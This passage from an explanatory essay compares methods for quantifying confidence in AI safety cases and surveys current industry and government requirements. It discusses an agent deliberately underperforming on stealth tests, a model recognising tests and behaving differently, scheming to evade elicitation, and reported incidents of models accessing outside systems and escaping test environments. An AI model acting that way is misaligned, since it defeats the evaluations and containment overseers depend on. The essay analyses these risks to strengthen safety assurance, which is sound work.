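| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are connected | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each depends on the success of the one before | Multiply 90% by the later claims' confidences given the earlier ones (89% and 95%) | 76% |
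| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average the confidences, weighted by importance (50%, 20% and 30%) | 86% |
| They overlap so much that the strongest covers everything | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The choice of formula therefore matters more than any plausible adjustment to the three inputs. The weighted average is particularly easy to misuse. It is correct if only one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But if a coding agent will do three kinds of work over three months and must be safe in all of them, confidence cannot exceed the 80% for the weakest claim, so an average of 86% would be too high.

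### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation. It starts with a list of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claims, the evidence or the steps between them. Assessors try to eliminate each defeater with further evidence or argument, and report how many they have eliminated. If they have eliminated seven out of ten, they write the result as 7|10, which is a count and not a 70% probability that the claim is true.

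The count gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one. If a new reviewer finds ten more defeaters, the count falls from 7|10 to 7|20, although the system has not changed and people now understand it better. The list of defeaters is more useful than the count because reviewers can see from it exactly what remains unresolved.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Bayes' rule suggests that this depends on what the reviewer had already taken into account. Suppose a reviewer considers a claim 90% likely if a test's scoring was reliable and 0% likely if it wasn't, because the claim would then have no support. A reviewer who had already allowed for a 20% chance of bad scoring starts at 72% and rises to 90% when the scoring is confirmed to be sound. A reviewer who had never considered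 bad scoring starts at 90%, drops to 72% after giving it the same 20% chance, and returns to 90% when the scoring is confirmed.

### Bayesian networks and conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show which statements directly affect others. Assessors supply a probability for each statement that has no arrow leading to it. For every other statement, they supply a probability for each true-or-false combination of the statements that directly affect it. Software then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the top claim. Unlike the simpler formulas, a network can represent a shared assumption. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright used a network to study how much confidence a second leg adds.

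Bloomfield and Rushby's example concerns software that has passed its tests. The tests depend on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. Engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the same written specification, so an error in the specification can make both wrong. With the figures they chose, software is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely after it passes. Correct software would pass 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 3. Requiring engineers to check beforehand that the specification is suitable for testing raises the ratio to about 7.5.

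The network shows where the testing is weak and how much a remedy would help. The method's main problem is that it needs many probabilities for which experts rarely have data. A statement that depends on four others, each true or false, needs 16, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" the numbers in this network. The answer is also wrong if someone leaves out an important arrow. A safety case does not usually record how its claims depend on one another, so Bloomfield and Rushby object to methods that generate a network from it automatically.

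Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the experts. They state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Suppose RobotCorp's experts are 90% sure that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and the company wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the good possibilities all lie at 1 in 100,000 and the bad ones just above 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean and representative tests, confidence in the claim is at least

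**0.9 × 0.970 / (0.9 × 0.970 + 0.1 × 0.050) ≈ 99.4%**

The 0.970 and 0.050 are the probabilities of 3,000 clean tests at the two failure rates.

The method can also be too cautious to be useful. If the experts say only that they are 90% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000, then in the worst case the true rate is either just below that figure or just above it. Clean tests are almost equally likely in both cases, so confidence stays at 90% however many tests the company runs.

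Bloomfield and Littlewood apply similar caution to doubt about the tests themselves. If a system completes 4,603 representative tests without failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But if there is a 1% chance that the tests were not representative, and engineers assume the worst in that case, the doubt roughly doubles:

**0.99 × 1% + 1% ≈ 2%**

More tests reduce the first term but not the second. For an AI agent that may recognise tests, the second term could be much larger. If reviewers think there is a 20% chance that the agent behaves differently in real use, no number of clean tests can raise this cautious estimate above 80%.

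### Dempster–Shafer methods

In ordinary probability, someone with strong but balanced evidence about a claim and someone with no evidence both assign it 50%. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by allowing some belief to remain uncommitted. For example, reviewers might assign 70% to the claim "the agent lacks the skill" and 10% to "the agent has it", and leave 20% uncommitted. The claim then gets a range from 70%, called belief, to 90%, called plausibility. The upper end is 90% because only 10% counts against the claim.

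The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced a rule for combining sources that multiplies their figures, discards contradictory combinations, and scales up the rest to total 100%. If two sources each assign 90% belief to a claim and leave 10% uncommitted, the combined belief is 99%. Like the product of doubts, this rule assumes that the sources are independent.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that the rule gives strange results when sources conflict. Suppose two reviewers consider why an agent failed a test. One gives 99% to a lack of skill and 1% to a scoring fault, while the other gives 99% to deliberate failure and 1% to a scoring fault. The scoring fault is the only explanation to which both give any weight, so the rule gives it 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. If each reviewer moves one percentage point from the favoured explanation to "uncommitted", the result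 changes to 49% for lack of skill, 49% for deliberate failure and 1.5% for a scoring fault.

Researchers have proposed many alternative rules. Bloomfield and Rushby think this variety shows that the theory is unsettled. They also think the theory is better suited to weighing evidence than to the logical steps higher up in a safety case. Recording ignorance separately still seems worthwhile for AI, where a reviewer may have little evidence for or against a claim.

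### Implausible results

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Most of the researchers who proposed the methods had supported them with a single example that gave a sensible answer. Only two methods had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers remained sensible. They found counterexamples to nine methods.

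One network method calculated confidence that a system was safe, based on an argument that its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods could give high overall confidence despite a weak claim if there were enough strong ones. For example, the simple average of claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

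Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these problems because assessors would reject a very weak claim before calculating anything. They add that someone who divides one test campaign into ten should have less confidence in each part. These answers are reasonable for a claim held with 0.01% confidence, but they help less with a claim at 70%, which one assessor might accept as true and another reject. Many claims about AI models are of this second kind.

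Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. Of the 19 people Simon Diemert and colleagues interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Verbal estimates can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. They also describe how numbers misled managers of the Challenger space shuttle, who relied on estimates that left out much of the uncertainty while engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

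Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Validation would mean comparing the calculated confidence with what later happened to many systems. This would be slow for aircraft because they rarely fail, and AI developers have very few completed safety cases to compare.

### A trial on a cyber safety case

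In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for a cyber inability argument, which is a safety case that an AI model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One lower claim is that the model would not give attackers significant help with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards. The evidence for this includes test results, such as the model scoring no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on a set of tasks. The other lower claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting this claim directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

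Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the template in 2025. They expanded the part about novel attacks into a hypothetical argument that the developer would detect any such attack and take the model offline within seven days. They had no access to human experts, so they used a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities of defeaters.

The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Its members were 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By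 their measure, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the website's users.

They then asked how likely eight defeaters in the template were to hold up. The panel put the chance that serious attacks would stay undisclosed at 69%, and the chance that developers would have reasons not to shut a system down at 67%. Seven of the eight estimates lay between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the possibility that a model would scheme and evade attempts to draw out its abilities by further training. If the eight were independent, the chance that none held up would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these problems while completing the case.

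When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The seven estimates may also be close because the model had only a general impression that such problems were likely. Success on Metaculus questions offers limited reassurance, because people could check the answers to those questions.

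To calculate overall confidence, the researchers chose hypothetical figures instead of using the panel. Each of the three claims below has a side-claim, for example that a test of the emergency procedure resembled a real emergency.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day. | 60% | 80% | 48% |
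| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection. | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day of learning that the safety case no longer holds. | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A further side-claim, held with 80% confidence, is that no time passes between these steps. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17% confidence that the whole process takes at most seven days. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a minimum confidence of 0%. This minimum is valid however the claims are connected, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues say that the method assumes independence.

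Bloomfield and Rushby reconsidered the example and concluded that multiplication is exactly right for it, because each step is conditional on the one before. They report 21.8%, but this omits the side-claim about delays. Including it brings the figure back to 17%.

For either method to give 95%, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%. In a complete safety case with 70 such figures, each would have to be about 99.9%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought such confidence would be extremely hard to justify. One claim depends on whether executives would shut down a profitable product, and no test can settle that in advance. The steps also share staff and a budget, so their failures may be connected in ways that nobody can measure. Assessors also cannot easily estimate the risk that remains if monitoring misses a novel attack, because nobody has seen such an attack before.

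They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are better for comparing options than for measuring absolute confidence. One defeater in their example was that earlier novel attacks had gone undetected for weeks. If refuting it raised the first figure in the table from 60% to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Another defeater was that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. If refuting it raised the relevant figure from 80% to 90%, overall confidence would rise only to 20%. This comparison is more reliable than the totals because, when confidences are multiplied, raising one from 60% to 85% multiplies the total by 1.42, whatever the other figures are.

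The researchers also proposed a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. It adds the probability that the defeater is valid to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. With equal weights, the undetected attacks scored 1.38 and the shutdown procedure 0.85. But the gains were only 0.08 and 0.03, so the scores depend almost entirely on guesses about probability and effort.

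### The RobotCorp case by two methods

The RobotCorp case has four leaf claims and a side-claim that the agent has no other route to harm. Suppose reviewers assign these illustrative confidences:

- Leaf A, that the merging software rejects changes without a ticket: 99%
- Leaf B, that reviewers and checking tools catch nearly all other harmful changes: 90%
- Leaf C, that the access rules give the agent no permission to alter the company's systems: 99%
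- Leaf D, that the agent lacks the skill to get round those rules unnoticed: 90%
- The side-claim that there is no other route to harm: 95%

All five claims are necessary, so the older Assurance 2.0 formulas apply. The doubts about them add up to 27%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 73%. If the claims are independent, multiplying the five confidence figures gives 75%.

A Bayesian network can take account of a connection between Leaves B and D. Suppose RobotCorp tested its reviewers with harmful changes that the agent wrote on request. If the agent held back, those changes were easier to catch than the ones it could really make, and its failures in the stealth tests are misleading too. The reviewers give a 10% chance that it held back. They think that B and D are each 95% likely to be true if it did not and 45% likely if it did. Each leaf still has an overall confidence of 90%,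 but the probability that both are true is

**0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.45² ≈ 83%**

This is slightly more than the 81% we would get if the two leaves were independent. Multiplying this result by the other three confidences gives 78% for the top claim. The shared assumption raises confidence a little here because the top claim needs both leaves, and they tend to fail together. When two arguments support the same claim, a shared assumption weakens their combined support.

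The methods differ when new evidence arrives. Until then, they nearly agree, and the network hardly seems worth the extra work. If RobotCorp finds a log showing that the agent did hold back in the stealth tests, the obvious response is to lower Leaf D to 45%, but the network lowers Leaf B to 45% as well.

| Method | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts, with only Leaf D revised | At least 73% | At least 28% |
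| Product, with only Leaf D revised | 75% | 38% |
| Bayesian network | 78% | 19% |

Reviewers who multiplied the confidences would also get 19% if they revised Leaf B first, but no step in the calculation requires them to. The network's result is below the supposed minimum of 28% because the figure for Leaf B was out of date, and the sum of doubts gives a valid minimum only if the figures are right.

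## What standards a safety case should meet

Whether 78% confidence in the RobotCorp case is enough depends on what the company would gain from its coding agent and how much harm a failure could do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

### How much confidence is enough

A simple rule is to release a system only if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. If p is the probability of the harm, H its size and B the benefit, the rule is

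**p × H < B, or p < B / H**

Suppose the agent would be worth $1 million over three months. If the worst it could do were to shut down a factory, at a cost of $5 million, RobotCorp could accept any probability of a shutdown below 1 in 5. If it could cause $200 billion of damage, the limit would be 1 in 200,000.

The rule also determines how confident we must be in the safety case. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the chance of harm is 1 in 100 if the case is wrong, and ignore any risk that remains if it is right. The expected harm is then the probability that the case is wrong × 1/100 × H, so that probability must be below 100 × B / H.

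| Possible harm | Highest acceptable probability | Confidence needed in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 5 | None, since a 1 in 100 risk is already acceptable |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 90% |
| $200 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 99.95% |

At 78% confidence, the agent is acceptable if the worst it can do is stop a factory, but not if it can cause $1 billion of damage. For a $200 billion harm, RobotCorp would also need a top claim 20 times stricter than its current target of 1 in 10,000.

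The harms a safety case considers determine how strong its evidence must be, since evidence that is good enough for a smaller harm may be far too weak for a larger one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

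The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. RobotCorp would receive the $1 million, while most of a $200 billion loss would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, so a regulator might reasonably want the expected harm to be far below the benefit. RobotCorp should also compare releasing the agent now with waiting. If another month of testing would settle the doubt, releasing now gains only a month's benefit, about $333,000, and the acceptable probability falls by two thirds.

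Small risks also add up over time. If a developer only just met the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, and renewed its approval every three months for ten years, the total risk would be 3.9%, assuming the risks were independent. With ten such developers it would be 33%. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse harms, and suggest adapting the "risk matrix" used in aviation, which combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity. For AI, the severities might range from the loss of 10 to 100 lives to "total human disempowerment". With a matrix, people don't have to put a value on such an outcome, but they still have to decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are unacceptable.

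### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence people require should depend on how serious a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. It makes sense to demand much more confidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

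Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. By this reasoning, safety reviewers should report 78% and let executives or regulators judge whether it is enough. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure.

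Heather Douglas strengthened the reply in 2000 by showing that the problem arises before anyone calculates a probability. Her examples included studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it, and risks either raising a false alarm or missing a danger.

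AI testers face similar choices when they score ambiguous results. Suppose RobotCorp runs 300 stealth tests and the agent never clearly succeeds, but in six of them it deletes a log for no obvious reason. The 95% upper limit on the agent's success rate is 1% if the scorers count the deletions as tidying up, and about 4% if they count them as stealth. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scorers report both figures. Otherwise they have made part of the decision themselves, and the people accountable for any harm may not know it.

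### Probabilities too small to support

One objection to numerical thresholds is that no available evidence could support a figure like 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, RobotCorp would need 600,000 three-month periods without harm, or 150,000 years. A calculation could produce a figure that low, but it might be wrong. If one safety argument in 1,000 contains an unnoticed fatal mistake, we can infer little about the actual risk from a result of 1 in 200,000. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about assurances that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth.

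The objection is right about the evidence, but it does not show the threshold is too strict. If a harm would cost $200 billion and nobody can show it is unlikely enough, RobotCorp has a reason not to run the risk for $1 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies similar reasoning without a numerical threshold. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a dangerous-capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

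Reducing the possible harm is often more practical than trying to prove it improbable. If RobotCorp could limit the worst loss to $1 billion, for example by cutting the agent off from every system outside the company, the confidence it needs would fall from 99.95% to about 90%. RobotCorp would need good evidence that the limit holds, but that evidence would mostly concern networks and access rules, which engineers understand much better than the agent's abilities.

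This does not help with a harm that has no upper limit. If H is the end of humanity, B / H is close to zero and the rule forbids almost everything, perhaps including waiting. People then have to compare how much each option changes the total risk, and they disagree widely about that.

### Four positions on the evidence

The strictest position is to require proof wherever a failure could be catastrophic. The best argument for it is that testing cannot provide 99.95% confidence, whereas a proof holds even if the system is trying to defeat it. But a proof about an AI system depends on premises about the world that nobody can prove, so strictly applying this requirement would amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome that, but they would have to defend the requirement as a ban, despite the benefits people would lose and the possibility that less careful developers would carry on. The requirement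 is easier to defend for the software that confines an AI system.

Bloomfield and Rushby would allow non-deductive evidence only at the leaves of a deductive argument, where it supports the lowest-level claims. Safety case writers must then state every assumption as a claim, which reviewers can challenge. But writers can still meet this rule by adding a claim such as "there is no other route to harm" and giving it little support. Treating well-supported leaves as true also hides how small doubts about them add up. The position is convincing about the form of the argument, but reviewers also need a rule for how strong its support must be.

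Others would require explicit probabilities. Without them, nobody can compare a safety case with a threshold, and when two reviewers both write "adequate", one may mean 80% and the other 99.9%. Recorded probabilities also let people check later whose judgement was good, which is hard to do for mathematicians because so few of them recorded any. However, experts often have no data to support their figures, and readers may trust an invented number more than they should. Using ranges answers much of this criticism. Even a range as wide as 60% to 95% is precise enough to reject a case that needs 99.95% confidence. If the case needs 90%, which falls inside the range, reviewers need more evidence before deciding.

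The last position is to rely on expert judgement, provided that other experts attack it. The main argument for this is that the worst faults in a safety case are usually omissions, which no formula can detect. Clymer and colleagues propose that a third-party red team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators decide after several exchanges between the two sides. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, panels of outside experts that often hold a formal vote and let the public take part. They also want regulators to fund red teams so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

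However, experts on both sides may share a blind spot, as specialists did about several of the problems AI settled in 2026. Feakins and colleagues add that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a stronger argument against replacing safety cases than against using the two together.

### Criticism of safety cases themselves

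Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results in its favour. Reviewers can check the finished argument, but they may not notice a hazard it leaves out. Leveson would rather have engineers start by asking how the system could cause harm.

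Her critique followed a disaster that seemed to support it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had led the work on it. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, published in 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. According to Clymer and colleagues, Haddon-Cave proposed risk cases to make evaluators concentrate on how a system might fail.

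The Nimrod's thirty years of flying was evidence of its safety, but engineers had added air-to-air refuelling long after the original design, so much of the record came from a different kind of use. Anyone who read the full list of hazards in the safety case could also have found the unfinished entries. The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can give false assurance when nobody wants to find problems. It is weaker evidence against safety cases as a method, because the same people might have done an equally careless hazard analysis under another method.

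Some AI safety researchers have similar worries. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer will stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that work on a proper safety case continues until engineers retire the system, so it should lead to more evidence and more testing. This is a good defence of proper safety cases, but a company under pressure to release a product may still write a poor one.

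### Seven candidate rules

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines into hard standards where they can, like the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that rigid standards would make it harder to fit a safety case to a particular system. Rules about what a developer must report largely avoid this dispute, because they leave the developer free to choose its argument. Seven such rules would address weaknesses found in both mathematics and AI testing.

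Developers should state in advance what would refute each claim. RobotCorp could record, before testing, that it will withdraw Leaf D if the agent succeeds at more than two of 300 stealth tasks. It could not then keep the claim by making an exception for tasks that involve backup logs. This takes almost no effort, but a developer can choose a condition that is sure not to refute its claim, so somebody else should approve the choice.

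Reporting detection power would show which searches had little chance of finding anything. A red team would have to say how many planted flaws it found and how many false alarms it raised. Creating realistic flaws takes a lot of work, and the result goes out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

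If developers had to show that their tests represent real use, reviewers could spot a set of 10,000 tests that is only 50 scenarios with small changes, or one that the model easily recognises as a test. The evidence has to come from records of use, which may contain private information and don't exist for a new product. RobotCorp could first give the agent to a few teams doing low-risk work, then use the records from those teams to design the tests for a wider release.

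For an argument from analogy, the developer would name the link that makes the known case relevant and give a prediction that would probably fail without it. If RobotCorp relied on its old agent's record, it might cite the two agents' similar training and predict similar error rates on a sample of new tasks. Writing this down takes little effort, but the rule might force developers to set aside much of their evidence from model organisms until somebody shows that planted traits resemble natural ones.

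A list of shared assumptions would have shown RobotCorp that Leaves B and D can both fail if the agent held back during testing. Marking all the claims that depend on each assumption is quicker than checking every pair of items for a connection, since 20 pieces of evidence make 190 pairs. Even a careful list will probably be incomplete, because some assumptions go unnoticed.

Reviewers should also reopen a case when models or attackers grow stronger, since a new AI model exposed a weakness in the signature scheme HAWK that earlier reviews had missed. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and to revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates the case. They point out that users may find new ways around the safeguards, and that a system that learns during use may acquire dangerous knowledge. But AI companies release new models so often that constant review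 could take up the time of people who would otherwise be improving safety. A fixed trigger would reduce the time spent on reviews. For example, RobotCorp might repeat its red-teaming whenever a new model outperforms the tools used in its last red team by an agreed margin.

Finally, outsiders should try to find flaws in the case. They are the best protection against omissions because they have less reason to want the case to succeed. They need time, money and access to confidential material. A team that hopes for another contract from the developer may be too lenient, but a regulator could avoid this problem by choosing the team and charging the developer for its work.

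### What companies and governments now require

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 that contain several of these rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

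Under the guidelines, which the journalist 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case covers the model's training, the sandbox that confines it and the monitoring of its behaviour. A member of another team looks for gaps in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

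The guidelines also require developers to trace what a misaligned model has been used for, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Such a model might have generated training data for other models or graded their answers. A record of these uses is close to a list of shared assumptions, since several models may depend on one model behaving well.

These checks rely heavily on OpenAI's own staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns months before the company's models escaped their test environments, and that executives told them testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's decision to fire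 them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme. All three have a grievance, but the weakness they describe is real. A dissent report is useful only if its author can dissent without fear of retaliation, and some of the leaders with a veto are also responsible for getting the training done.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Outsiders can compare such reports with what the company's safety documents predicted.

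Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. These provisions mainly concern when a company reviews its evidence and who sees it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares such documents, finds that developers typically plan to test models during training and before and after deployment, and say they intend to explore outside oversight. That intention is much weaker than a rule that outsiders must try to break the case.

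The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers that sign it must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. They can also argue by analogy, skipping some of the work if a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, but only if no known difference between the two is likely to raise the risk.

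OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the code. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, sets in advance the performance levels that would signal possible danger, and adds a safety margin. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the company relies on expert judgement rather than a calculated probability.

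California's SB 53 works mostly through disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify what they say. The report argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Without these, officials would have little to check the disclosures against.

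The table compares OpenAI's training guidelines with the two sets of government requirements.

| Rule | OpenAI's training guidelines | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in advance what would refute the claim | Partly: a plan to pause if a new problem may invalidate the case | Yes: conditions under which the justification would fail | Partly: developers publish the capability thresholds they use |
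| Report detection power | Partly: monitors must catch most known kinds of misbehaviour | Partly: general standards for rigorous testing | No |
| Show that tests represent use | Partly: developers track whether a model adapts to tests | Partly: results should be a guide to behaviour outside the tests | No |
| Name the link behind each analogy | None reported | Partly: conditions for relying on an earlier, similar model | No |
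| List shared assumptions | Partly: developers trace later uses of a misaligned model | No specific rule | No |
| Reopen the case | Yes, if a new problem may invalidate it | Yes, if something undermines the justification | Partly: yearly review of the developer's framework |
| Have outsiders try to break it | Partly: an internal dissent report, and access for auditors | Mostly: outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclosure only: developers say how far outsiders took part |

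The UK has no comparable requirements. In a statement of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute sets out the practices it considers most urgent and hopes they will later inform formal standards, but it does not want to make them compulsory. It could hardly do so alone, since it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

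Agreement on an acceptance threshold is further off than agreement on rules for evidence. SB 53 and the EU code leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by capability but sets no maximum acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the limit or what a developer would have to show to exceed it.
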